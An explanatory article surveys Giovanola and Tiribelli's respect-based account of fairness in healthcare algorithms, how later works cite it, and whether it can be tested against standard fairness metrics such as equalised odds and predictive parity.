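# Reception and criticism of Giovanola and Tiribelli's respect-based account of AI fairness

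## What do Giovanola and Tiribelli say fairness in AI requires?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer models treat people justly when they make or inform decisions. Organisations use machine learning, software that learns patterns from past data, to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a place in a medical programme. Computer scientists have done much of the work on fairness, mostly by looking for bias and trying to remove it. In 2022 two Italian philosophers, Benedetta Giovanola and Simona Tiribelli, argued that this is not enough. They hold that a fair system must respect the people it affects, both as moral equals and as particular individuals.

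Giovanola and Tiribelli both teach at the University of Macerata. Giovanola is a full professor of ethics who came to AI from political philosophy. The university's *Curriculum Vitae Benedetta Giovanola* lists a 2018 book on equality and respect in unequal societies, and she is president of a university spin-off on AI ethics. Tiribelli is an assistant professor who completed her doctorate at Macerata in 2021 with a dissertation on moral freedom in the algorithmic era, according to the university's page *Simona Tiribelli*.

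Giovanola and Tiribelli set out their account in two English papers. *Weapons of moral construction?* (2022), published in January, deals with algorithmic decision-making in general. *Beyond bias and discrimination* (2022), published in May, applies the account to machine-learning algorithms in healthcare. It starts with the technical debate, moves to moral philosophy, and ends with demands on designers and policymakers. Their shorter Italian article, *Equità e decisioni algoritmiche* (2022), covers similar ground to the January paper.

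### From bias to disrespect

Giovanola and Tiribelli's argument starts from two assumptions they find in the technical literature, that fairness means non-discrimination and that non-discrimination means the absence of bias. Their main example is a 2018 article by the physician Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues, who sorted the biases of healthcare algorithms into four types, according to whether they come from the model's design, its training data, its use by clinicians or its interactions with patients. The training data may include too few patients from a minority for the model to learn the right pattern for them. Clinicians may become so used to false alarms about one group that they stop responding to any alarms about it. Patients with good historical reasons for mistrust may withhold information, which leaves the model with even less data to learn from.

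Rajkomar and colleagues also defined a fair result in three ways: equal outcomes for patients in different groups, equally accurate performance, or an equal allocation of resources. All three concern who gets what. Developers check for them with group fairness metrics, which are statistical tests that compare a model's decisions or errors across groups.

Giovanola and Tiribelli object that these definitions of fairness can conflict, so that a model with fair outcomes may allocate resources unfairly, and that satisfying all of them at once is extremely hard if not impossible. They also criticise the usual way of seeking neutrality, which is to delete sensitive attributes such as race and gender from the data. In medicine, for example, biological differences between the sexes can change how well a drug works, so a model without the relevant variable may become both less accurate and more discriminatory.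 Deletion also removes data that designers need to audit the model for bias. To show that it does not guarantee a fair result, they cite a US hospital programme that favoured White patients over sicker Black patients because it used past spending to measure need.

Giovanola and Tiribelli give the example of a US health insurer that uses an algorithm from which the developers have removed every sensitive trait. The algorithm still uses data on who smokes, which looks like a neutral fact with an obvious bearing on medical costs. It may rate a smoker as someone who will run up expenses by choice, is in no financial need, and is less likely to recover if she falls ill. She then pays a higher rate, or is placed at the bottom of the waiting list for a subsidised programme or left off it. But smoking in the United States is especially common among people in harsh social and economic conditions,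 who already have poor access to treatment and insurance, so using this apparently neutral variable makes their disadvantage worse.

Not all unequal treatment is wrong. A fire brigade, for example, may select recruits for physical fitness. Giovanola and Tiribelli adopt the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's view that wrongful discrimination is a form of disrespect, "the absence of appropriate responsiveness to someone's standing as a person". On this view, an act may be disrespectful to someone's status as an equal because of the reasons behind it or because of its consequences.

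This respect is what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect in 1977. He contrasted it with appraisal respect, the esteem that depends on how highly we rate someone's character. Recognition respect is respect for persons as persons. We owe it to everyone equally, whatever their merits, because everyone has the same moral worth. The philosopher Ian Carter adds that it requires us to treat people as "opaque", meaning that we grant them equal standing without first looking inside them to rank them by their merits and faults.

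Giovanola and Tiribelli treat discrimination as a form of disrespect, so they see its harm as going beyond unfair distribution. They argue that it creates a society of unequals, in which people no longer recognise one another as equals, and that it lends legitimacy to unfair shares, which can then become built into institutions. Fairness therefore includes preventing discrimination, and the rest of their argument is about what else it includes.

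### Fair shares and equal relations

The distributive dimension of fairness concerns who gets which benefits, burdens and opportunities. Here Giovanola and Tiribelli draw on two principles from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

Fair equality of opportunity requires more than the absence of legal barriers. Social position should not decide people's real chances. Giovanola (2023) explains in *Giustizia sociale* that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, wherever in society they start. People's chances of getting a given post may still vary with their ability.

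Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. In Giovanola's reading, a fair redistribution takes account of people's actual circumstances and gives most to those who have least. Rawls treats the difference principle and fair equality of opportunity as two parts of a single principle, which comes after a guarantee of equal basic liberties. Neither of the 2022 papers lists that guarantee among the components of fairness.

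Giovanola and Tiribelli test whether fairness could be a matter of distribution alone by examining luck egalitarianism, the view that shares should reflect people's choices but not their luck. Luck egalitarians separate brute luck, over which a person has no control, from option luck, the result of a risk taken more or less deliberately. They hold that society should compensate people for bad brute luck but let them bear the consequences of their own gambles. Critics such as Elizabeth Anderson and Samuel Scheffler reply that this abandons "negligent victims", those who end up badly off through risks they chose. Abandoning them deprives them of resources and also marks them as citizens of lesser worth. Giovanola and Tiribelli do not connect this criticism to the smoker in the insurance example, but she looks very much like such a victim, since the algorithm treats her habit as a choice whose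 consequences she must bear.

Giovanola and Tiribelli conclude from this dispute that fairness also has a socio-relational dimension, which concerns whether people relate to one another as equals. They draw on the relational egalitarians Anderson and Scheffler for the idea that moral equality is secure only where people recognise each other as equals in their dealings.

The German political philosopher Rainer Forst supplies a more definite requirement with his right to justification, under which no one should be subject to relations that others cannot adequately justify to them. The demand is general and reciprocal, in that each person counts as someone who can both ask for reasons and give them. Forst treats this as a question of power, of "who decides what". A patient who receives the share of care she ought to receive could still have a complaint under this principle if nobody could tell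 her why she received it.

### Respect for particular individuals

Giovanola and Tiribelli then extend respect from what people have in common to what makes each person different. They draw on Robert Noggle, who argued in 1999 that a person is more than an instance of rational agency. In his view, each person has a particular life and psychology, with her own attachments, goals and commitments, and respect for persons should include respect for her as that individual. They add Bernard Williams's notion of "ground projects", the commitments that give a life its meaning.

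Giovanola and Tiribelli say fairness also requires respect for particular individuals, which means paying attention to people's aims and circumstances, and to how their relationships affect what they are able to choose. This is in tension with Carter's opacity, since equal respect requires us not to grade people before we treat them as equals. In a later article, Giovanola describes the two kinds of respect as complementary, with one responding to the moral equality of persons and the other to the differences between them. She also ties respect for particular individuals to civic friendship and social solidarity, which the healthcare paper does not list as requirements of fairness.

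Its place in the structure is easy to miss. Respect for particular individuals is not a further component beside the Rawlsian principles and the right to justification. Giovanola and Tiribelli first ground those three in equal moral worth, and then observe that putting them into effect depends on conditions that differ from one person to the next. The same opportunity may be real for one patient and useless to another. Those differences give rise to claims of their own. (A little further on, the wording is stronger, and both kinds of respect ground all three components.)

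### Two lists of components

Each paper names three components of fairness. Both include fair equality of opportunity and an equal right to justification. The third component changed between January and May, from fair equality of relationship in *Weapons of moral construction?* to the difference principle in the healthcare paper.

Giovanola and Tiribelli give no reason for the change. The healthcare paper cites the earlier paper once, in a footnote about the technical literature, and does not mention that the earlier list was different. Tiribelli (2023) repeats the May list without comment in *Beyond Bias and Discrimination*, a plain-language summary of the healthcare paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

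The substitution leaves the May version with two distributive components out of three, and the right to justification is the only one that Giovanola and Tiribelli assign to the socio-relational dimension. The argument still includes the ideal of a society of equals, but no component is named after it any longer.

### What a healthcare algorithm would have to do

Contrary to common practice, Giovanola and Tiribelli want healthcare algorithms to use sensitive attributes such as gender, age and race to find out who may need extra help. They suggest including health matters such as mental illness too. Fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle require what they call compensatory tools, which are additional health measures, support or facilities that make up for a social disadvantage, with most attention to the least advantaged. The model's biases must still be corrected, a task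 they would give to auditing algorithms, but this does not by itself help a patient who cannot take up what the model offers.

A system built to help disadvantaged groups could treat every member of such a group as needy. Giovanola and Tiribelli address this danger with what they call the "explicitly" clause, under which patients receive compensatory help if they explicitly request it. Their example is an elderly person who wants to join a health programme that takes applications only online. She may need help with the form, or she may be able to fill it in herself. The system fails her if it ignores her need for help or if it classes her as vulnerable when she is not. In both cases nobody has listened to her, and she can feel that she has not been recognised as a particular individual.

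Giovanola and Tiribelli word the clause in two different ways. They first appear to make any compensatory help conditional on the patient's request. A few sentences later, they write that the system should display compensatory options when the patient asks for them "or" when it has properly recognised her need, which would let the algorithm offer them without a request.

For the clause to work, the system has to show patients what profile or label it has given them, and why, so that they can help bring the profile into line with their actual needs and projects. Giovanola and Tiribelli also mention semi-structured interviews that the system could not use for profiling, but do not describe how these would run.

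The right to justification extends this demand to the whole process. A patient may ask for reasons about the data the system used, how it processed them, and the decision it reached. Someone whose insurance rate has gone up, or who is refused access to a facility by the system, should learn which data and correlations produced the profile behind that result. Giovanola and Tiribelli think that an adequate explanation often does not require full disclosure, and they want designers to make systems intelligible to patients without infringing companies' intellectual property.

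They give two reasons why such explanations matter. Patients who know the reasons for a decision can contest it and ask for changes, which reduces the imbalance of power between them and those who design and run the system. Explanations also help patients resist epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. Giovanola and Tiribelli argue that algorithms are becoming determinants of health in their own right, and that patients who cannot question these algorithms have no part in shaping them.

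Giovanola and Tiribelli give policymakers three tasks. Policymakers must judge when an algorithm is the best option in a sector as important as healthcare, and they must provide structures and assistance for patients who contest a result. They should also prohibit a healthcare algorithm "when a person's request for justification cannot be fulfilled", which is the most drastic demand in the paper. Tiribelli's later summary leaves out the prohibition and refers instead to social support for people whose request goes unfulfilled, a much milder remedy.

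### What the authors leave open

Giovanola and Tiribelli present their work as conceptual clarification, to be done before anyone tries to build a value into technology. They call on engineers to turn sensitive attributes into reliable indicators of who needs compensatory help and to find ways of explaining a model to the patients it affects. They invite "novel technical and policy-oriented tools" for each component of fairness but do not supply them, and the paper contains no worked example of a system that meets all three requirements.

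Tiribelli takes up part of the agenda in her 2023 article *Inequalities and artificial intelligence*. She again rejects parity models, systems that developers adjust until they perform equally for all, because they equalize outputs but leave real inequalities unchanged. She proposes instead using AI's ability to find patterns to investigate why an unfair bias arises in a given social setting and which historical power relations it reflects.

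Giovanola and Tiribelli also leave two philosophical questions open in their healthcare paper. The first is whether resources, opportunities or outcomes should be distributed fairly. They note the long dispute over this and do not take a side. The second is how far the requirements should vary from place to place. They suggest that in countries with more progressive welfare states, people expect public institutions to distribute healthcare fairly and hold those institutions responsible for the tools they use. Questions of distribution there would therefore fall more to policy than to businesses or healthcare providers.

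## Who cites the account, and what do they use it for?

Other researchers cite Giovanola and Tiribelli's account mainly through the healthcare paper. In April 2026 OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, counted 156 citations of it: 3 in 2022, 30 in 2023, 53 in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 15 so far in 2026. Crossref, which counts the references publishers send it, had 139 citations for the healthcare paper and 26 for the general paper of January 2022. Annual citations of the healthcare paper levelled off after 2024, and the 2026 figure covers too few months to show whether they have since fallen.

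The gap between the two papers matters because their lists of components differ. A reader who follows up a citation will probably find the May version and may never learn that the earlier list included fair equality of relationship.

Citation counts are a poor measure of influence because they give the same weight to a work that builds on an argument, one that attacks it, and one that only names it in a string of references. They can include self-citations, and they can miss government guidance, where an account of fairness in healthcare might have the most effect. Among the more than 150 citing works, a paper on forecasting and a workbook for British civil servants use the account in very different ways, which the total doesn't show. Two works are too few to represent the rest.

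### Respect in forecasting

*Prejudiced Futures?* (2025) deals with the ethics of time series forecasting, in which a model predicts future values from past ones. It credits Giovanola and Tiribelli with the view that fairness "cannot be reduced merely to nondiscrimination or statistical parity". (Statistical parity is a group fairness metric that a model meets when every group receives favourable predictions at the same rate.) The paper also adopts their division of fairness into distributive and socio-relational dimensions and their demand for respect for particular individuals.

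It then uses this last demand to criticise the way predictive models commonly generalise across a population. Such generalising can hide what is distinctive about the population's members, and so fail to respect them as individuals whose claims depend on their circumstances. The paper judges forecasting by Giovanola and Tiribelli's idea of fairness, so it makes real use of their argument.

*Prejudiced Futures?* changes the argument slightly. It describes relational fairness as treating people with dignity and acknowledging their identities and needs, whereas in the healthcare paper relational fairness comes down to the right to justification. A model can meet one standard without meeting the other. For example, a forecaster could build a more finely grained model that captured people's needs much better, and those people might still have no way of finding out why it had classed them as a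 risk.

The objection to generalising is also broader than anything Giovanola and Tiribelli propose. Taken literally, it would count against every statistical forecast, because all of them generalise from many cases. Giovanola and Tiribelli accept that a healthcare system will profile patients, but ask that it show each patient the profile and let the patient help correct it.

### The Alan Turing Institute's workbook

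In *AI Fairness in Practice*, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) offer guidance to UK civil servants who plan, buy or use AI systems. They wrote it at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, as one of eight workbooks that update the government's official 2019 AI ethics guidance. Its examples come from healthcare. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission each wrote a section.

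Leslie and colleagues cite the healthcare paper twice, both times in the paragraph that gives a moral reason for placing non-discrimination and equality at the core of fairness. Their reason is that each person has intrinsic and equal worth, so everyone deserves equal respect and concern. Although people attach many meanings to fairness, Leslie and colleagues find considerable agreement about this core.

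Leslie and colleagues cite the paper in endnote 24, along with books by Craig Carr and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, to support the statement that respect and concern rest on the "common dignity and humanity of every person". In endnote 27 they cite it to support the statement that discrimination is wrongful when decisions, institutions or social structures fail to respect people's equal moral standing. It appears there between books by the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni and by Eidelson, from whom Giovanola and Tiribelli took their view of discrimination.

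Both citations are accurate, but they draw on the healthcare paper's premises, not its conclusion. Giovanola and Tiribelli share these premises with older writers, several of whom appear in the same notes, so the workbook's paragraph would be just as well supported without citing them. They argue that fairness requires much more than non-discrimination, but the workbook cites them to support a view centred on non-discrimination.

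The two are closer than this makes them sound. Leslie and colleagues describe "discriminatory non-harm", the duty not to harm people through discrimination or discriminatory harassment, as a minimum threshold. Above it they set an ideal of fair outcomes for all people as moral equals. They also tell project teams to look beyond whether rules are applied consistently and consider how opportunities are distributed and what material conditions people need to benefit from them. A box on social justice mentions access to the resources for a full working and social life, recognition of cultural difference, and reparations for past injustice.

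Giovanola and Tiribelli would agree with much of this. But the box cites no sources, and Leslie and colleagues derive the duty to consider social justice from the Public Sector Equality Duty, a legal requirement on public bodies in Great Britain. The duty also has a different status, since a system that did no discriminatory harm and nothing for the worst off would meet the workbook's minimum threshold of fairness but still be unfair under the difference principle.

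One of the workbook's examples closely resembles a case in Giovanola and Tiribelli's healthcare paper, in which an elderly patient must apply online for a health programme. In the workbook, a health service offers an AI diagnosis system to all its registered patients through a smartphone app, then discovers that the app favours people who are younger, richer and more at ease with technology. Leslie and colleagues treat this as indirect discrimination, which a team would look for by comparing groups, and cite two works on the digital divide in healthcare. Giovanola and Tiribelli also consider whether the individual patient needs help with the form and whether anyone has asked her.

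The workbook comes closest to that question in what it calls system implementation fairness, which holds that staff should have enough training to use a system with "due regard to the unique circumstances of affected individuals". This places the duty on the people who operate the system, whereas Giovanola and Tiribelli would build part of it into the system itself.

The right to justification is harder to find. Leslie and colleagues say that a project's aims should be acceptable to the people it affects and fit their sense of justice. This is a kind of justification, but it applies to the project as a whole rather than to a decision about one patient. They also want teams to make their fairness metrics accessible to those people. But the series covers transparency and explainability in a separate workbook, so its treatment of fairness largely leaves out a patient's demand for reasons. For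 Giovanola and Tiribelli, the inability to provide those reasons is enough to make a system unfair.

In its section of Leslie and colleagues' workbook, the Equality and Human Rights Commission tells organisations not to use an AI system that they expect to lead to unlawful discrimination. Giovanola and Tiribelli would prohibit a healthcare algorithm when nobody can meet a patient's request for justification. They could therefore prohibit an opaque system that the Commission would allow because it has no discriminatory effects.

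### The authors' own channels

Tiribelli has taken the account to a wider audience herself. She wrote a Montreal summary of her healthcare paper with Giovanola, and its byline lists her as head of AI ethics for the outbreaks group of an AI-for-health initiative run by the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. She was also director of AI ethics at the Institute for Technology and Global Health, and in 2023 she co-wrote ethical principles for AI-based telemedicine.

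These posts gave her access to people who write health guidance, but they are not evidence that the World Health Organization or the outbreaks group adopted the account.

The Montreal summary calls for similar caution, because it refers to "the authors" in the third person although Tiribelli is one of them. A reader who skips the byline could mistake its praise for an outside assessment. It says that Giovanola and Tiribelli fill a gap in the literature and offer designers helpful suggestions. It also defends conceptual work that designers might otherwise think unnecessary, on the grounds that an organisation with no clear idea of what fairness demands can use the word as a mere label. This invites ethics washing, the use of ethical language to cover for business as usual.

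Tiribelli has also extended the account. The healthcare paper treats bias mostly as a fault for auditing algorithms to correct. Tiribelli (2025), in *Toward Healthcare (Social) Justice*, argues that gender and ethnic biases in healthcare AI are valuable as signals of the social relations that shape, often unfairly, who gets care and how well they do. She draws on ethical theories of affirmative action to propose compensatory measures in the design of these systems.

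This gives the compensatory tools of 2022 a philosophical backing they lacked. It also changes what a developer should do after finding a bias. A difference in past spending between Black and White patients skewed the US hospital programme. On the view Tiribelli now defends, that difference would be worth investigating as a fact about American healthcare, and a team that only adjusted the model until the difference vanished would lose this information.

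In her article on inequalities and AI, Tiribelli also argues that the ethical principles behind current AI design reflect an oversimplified and mainly Western understanding of ethics. She wants to use relational theories to decolonise them. This goes somewhat beyond the 2022 account, which relies largely on American and European philosophers.

### Fairness as the absence of bias

Clinical researchers still use the definition that Giovanola and Tiribelli set out to replace. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, searched five databases, found 11,133 papers and analysed the 467 that met their criteria. Their glossary defines AI fairness as "Absence of AI bias". They don't argue for this definition, so its use is not evidence that anyone considered and rejected the case against it.

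Of the 467 papers they reviewed, 435 (93%) used some notion of group fairness. Most of these compared a model's performance across groups, for example checking whether it detected a disease equally well in men and women, and about three in ten compared how often each group received a positive prediction. Race or ethnicity and sex or gender each featured in more than half of all the papers, and age in 30%. In 200 papers, the researchers identified bias without offering any way to reduce it.

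Only 20 papers used what Liu and colleagues call individual fairness. A model is fair in this sense if it gives similar results to similar people, or if its result for a person stays the same when the researcher changes that person's race or sex in the data. Despite the name, this is quite different from respect for particular individuals. The researcher decides which features make two patients similar, without considering the patients' own aims or asking them whether the comparison is a good one.

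All the studies used retrospective data, and two-thirds used only public datasets. Researchers can use old records to compare error rates, but not to find out whether a patient would have requested help or recognised herself in her profile. Much of what Giovanola and Tiribelli require happens when a patient interacts with a working system, which retrospective studies do not observe.

Liu and colleagues' view of fairness is broader than their definition. They count the use of AI to advance health equity among fairness techniques, and they want developers to consider sensitive attributes that matter medically. Their example is the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, a score that affects who receives a liver transplant. The score relies on creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to assess kidney function. Women typically have less creatinine than men, but the score applies the same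 standard to both sexes, so it underestimates women's kidney problems and lowers their chances of a transplant.

Giovanola and Tiribelli make the same point when they object to deleting gender from medical data. They would disagree with the definition of fairness as the absence of bias only after someone had corrected the score. By that definition, a score that was equally accurate for women and men would be fair, at least with respect to sex. On their account, it would still matter whether a patient could learn why she ranked where she did, and whether someone with little money and no help at home could use the place she was offered.

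The same habit appears in newer work on language models. *Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology*, published in December 2025, covers systems that help doctors choose cancer treatments. It pairs fairness with "avoidance of bias", though it adds fair access to health resources. It also recommends that people regularly review a sample of the AI's suggestions. Such reviews may well catch a faulty system, but they do not give a patient the reasons for the suggestion in her own case.

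### Similar ideas with other origins

Some writers on health AI look beyond bias and distribution. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, divide fairness into distributive, procedural and recognition fairness. Recognition fairness concerns whether a system respects human dignity and acknowledges the social conditions that affect health. This is close to the concerns of Giovanola and Tiribelli, but Zeng and colleagues cite a 1996 lecture by the philosopher Nancy Fraser for it, even if the similarity may suggest the influence of the healthcare paper. The one clear common source is Rawls, whom Zeng and colleagues cite for distributive fairness.

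Giorgia Pozzi, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, similarly finds that the debate about injustice in medical AI often focuses on the distribution of healthcare resources and on discriminatory algorithms. She draws on a 2023 work by Hull for the complaint that fairness critiques pay too much attention to the technology and too little to the social conditions around it.

*A scientometric analysis of fairness in health AI literature* reports that the European Commission gives fairness two dimensions: the just distribution of benefits and costs, free from unfair bias and discrimination, and the ability to contest decisions and seek effective redress. The Commission published this definition in its 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, before either of the 2022 papers appeared, so a later health guideline that combines the two ideas may owe nothing to Giovanola and Tiribelli. Their right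 to justification does go further than the second dimension, since a patient can have the right to appeal a decision and never learn the reasons for it.

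## Can the account be turned into tests for a real system?

A hospital can check whether its algorithm makes more mistakes about one group than another by counting the mistakes. Giovanola and Tiribelli offer no comparable measure of respect. They set no threshold at which treatment becomes respectful enough, and they say little about what to do when the components of fairness conflict. If a developer claimed to meet the standard and a patient disagreed, neither could prove the other wrong. A company could also endorse the standard without risk, because nobody could show that it had failed to meet it.

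The account's requirements could conflict. For example, staff who spend time explaining decisions to every patient have less time to give extra care to the worst off. Giovanola and Tiribelli rank two of the requirements in passing, when they write that the difference principle applies once society has secured fair equality of opportunity. They do not rank the right to justification against either principle.

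No published critic seems to have raised this objection against Giovanola and Tiribelli, but it is a common complaint about AI ethics principles. Luke Munn has argued that such principles are contested or incoherent, which makes them hard to apply, and that companies face no consequences for ignoring them. Giovanola and Tiribelli's account is more specific than most lists of principles, so how far the complaint applies to it depends on the details.

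### What the metrics measure

Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose patients for a care programme. It screens 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups the model finds 75% of those who need the programme and wrongly selects 5% of the rest. (The example is invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients screened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In need of the programme | 200 | 400 |
| In need and selected | 150 | 300 |
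| Not in need but selected | 40 | 30 |
| Total selected | 190 | 330 |
| Share of the group selected | 19% | 33% |
| Share of those selected who are in need (precision) | 79% | 91% |

D = 1 means that the model selects a patient, Y = 1 means that she needs the programme, and G is her group. The vertical bar means "given that".

Demographic parity, another name for statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

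P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The programme fails this test, with 19% against 33%. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity can rule out even a perfect model. If the hospital split its 520 places equally between the groups, a perfect model would have to give 60 places to people in group A who did not need them and turn away 140 people in group B who did.

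Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead. The model must select the same share of those in need in both groups, and the same share of those not in need:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

The programme passes. A weaker version, called equal opportunity, compares only people with the favourable outcome, here those in need. Despite its name, it falls far short of Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain why in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A lender could approve equal shares of the disabled and non-disabled applicants who would repay, even though discrimination by employers had made it harder for disabled people to repay.

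Predictive parity requires selection to mean the same thing in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The programme fails again, with 79% against 91%. A doctor who noticed this might start to take selections from group A less seriously.

### Why no model can pass every test

The hospital cannot solve this by tuning the model. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why in a study of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had correctly reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. The company that makes COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

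Chouldechova's proof uses an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group in need. FPR is the share of people not in need whom the model wrongly selects, FNR is the share of people in need whom it misses, and PPV is its precision. In the care programme, p is 0.2 for group A and 0.4 for group B, and the equation gives an FPR of 0.05 for both groups only because their precision differs. If the hospital equalised precision, at least one of the error rates would have to differ between the groups because their base rates differ. In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

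A hospital can still combine some of the tests. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that predictive parity can hold alongside the weaker equal opportunity test if the groups' false positive rates differ. In the care programme, if the hospital lowered precision for group B to 79% and still found 75% of those in need, it would wrongly select 80 people in that group instead of 30.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They required calibration, which means that in each group, about 30% of people with a score of 30% have the condition. They also required the average score to be the same in both groups among people who have the condition, and again among people who do not. A model can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal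 base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to human judges.

However, Erman, Furendal and Möller, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, discuss a proposal by the philosopher Otto Sahlgren to treat unequal base rates as a soft constraint that collective action could gradually remove, especially in a limited local setting. They agree that this is possible, but reply that someone still has to settle the moral questions of which criteria matter in a given case and whether wider use of the model is worth some inequality in the meantime.

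Giovanola and Tiribelli cite Chouldechova on the conflict between fairness metrics and take it as proof that AI fairness needs ethical reasoning. That conclusion follows, but Chouldechova's theorem does not directly support their larger claim that fairness has a socio-relational dimension. Someone could accept the theorem, choose equalised odds for a stated moral reason, and still believe that fairness is entirely about who gets what.

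### The same programme under the account

A hospital that had adopted equalised odds could report success even though it had missed 50 people in need in group A and 100 in group B. Under the right to justification, each of those 150 patients has an individual claim, whatever the group rates are, and an auditor could check much of that claim.

The auditor could find out whether all 2,000 patients received notice of the profile the model had given them, and whether the notice gave the reasons for the result. A sample of patients could try to explain those reasons in their own words. The auditor could then follow the appeals to see how many people made one, how long they waited and how many won a place. If nobody had ever won an appeal against a model that misses a quarter of those in need, the procedure would not be working. (Outside an invented example the hospital would have to estimate how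 many people it had missed, but it would need the same information to calculate equalised odds.)

Giovanola and Tiribelli propose none of these measures, so the auditor would have to decide, for example, how many patients must understand their notices. Forst's principle also requires an adequate justification, which counting notices cannot establish, because a notice can clearly explain a bad reason. The auditor would still have to judge whether the reason is adequate.

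Checking the two distributive components requires further choices. The hospital might regard group B as the worst off, since twice as many of its members need the programme. But a poor patient in group A who has no car and lives alone may be worse off than most people in group B. If the hospital could afford 50 home visits, it would have to choose among the sickest patients, the poorest, and those who find it hardest to reach a clinic. Giovanola and Tiribelli do not say how to identify the least advantaged or how much help is enough. Once a health authority had settled both points, checking that the visits took place would be routine.

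Respect for particular individuals has no agreed test. The hospital could record whether staff asked patients about their aims, whether patients could correct their profiles, and whether it gave compensatory help to those who requested it. These are signs of respect, but a system could show all of them and still fail a patient. She might correct every field in her profile and find none for what matters most to her, staying well enough to look after her husband. The hospital could add that field, but a standard test has to use the same questions for everyone, and this kind of respect concerns the things about each patient that those questions don't cover.

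### When the target is wrong

All these checks assume that the hospital has a sound measure of need. The US hospital programme that Giovanola and Tiribelli cite lacked one because its algorithm ranked patients by predicted cost, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk for extra care, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The algorithm did not use race. It looked fair when judged by cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But it did not look fair when judged by health, since Black patients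 at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

The explanation was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, and to mistrust and discrimination within healthcare, as reasons for the lower spending. Accurate predictions of cost therefore ranked Black patients too low for how sick they were. In a simulation that removed the gap in health, the Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

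They also trained new models that differed only in the outcome predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Review by doctors had done little to correct the original ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that ignored race and followed the scores.

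This algorithm would have passed a parity check on cost. A patient with a right to justification could have learned that the hospital was ranking people by expected spending, and objected that this was the wrong criterion, but she could not have discovered the racial pattern from her own case. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing groups statistically on health, so the study supports better metrics as much as it supports asking about reasons. Some of this work may become routine. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased target in data of this kind from a sample of only 1,024.

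The case supports Giovanola and Tiribelli's point that deleting sensitive attributes does not make a model fair. But the models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained also left out race, and one of them nearly doubled the share of Black patients because it was trained to predict a different target.

### Parity models and trade secrets

Giovanola and Tiribelli treat parity and the deletion of protected attributes as parts of one approach. They describe parity models as designed to avoid discrimination "by eliminating references to protected groups' identities", and list Hardt among their sources for such models. Yet Hardt and colleagues reject deletion, which they call "fairness through unawareness", as ineffective because other data can reveal race or gender.

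Their own method takes a finished score and uses each person's group to determine what decision the score leads to. They tried it on 301,536 US credit scores. With a single cutoff for everyone, Black people who would have repaid a loan found it much harder to get one than others who would have repaid. Separate cutoffs for each racial group removed that gap, and a lender using them to achieve equal opportunity would still make 92.8% of the maximum profit. Under equalised odds, the stricter test, the lender would make 80.2% of the maximum.

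The objection to deleting attributes therefore does not count against parity metrics in general. Giovanola and Tiribelli's other objection is unaffected, since equal error rates do not help a patient who cannot use the place she is offered. The right to justification also raises a problem that the metrics do not. To achieve equalised odds, Hardt and colleagues' method sometimes has to decide at random for people whose scores fall between two cutoffs. A patient who asked why she had missed out might have to be told that the decision was random. Someone would then have to justify the use of chance to her, and there may be a good justification.

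The second weak point is that Giovanola and Tiribelli do not say whether the patient's explanation or the company's intellectual property should take priority when designers cannot protect both. They call for prohibiting a system that cannot meet a request for justification, which suggests that the patient's explanation should take priority. Under that rule, a system would be banned if the only adequate explanation would reveal a trade secret and the company refused to reveal it. But they also hold that full disclosure is often unnecessary, and a company could use this to argue that whatever it is willing to reveal is adequate.

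The conflict may be rarer than it sounds. The most important fact about the algorithm in the Obermeyer case was that it predicted cost, which takes one sentence to say. A patient who wanted to know why she had ranked just below the 97th percentile would need far more detail about the model, and the company would have a stronger interest in keeping that detail secret.

### How far the replies go

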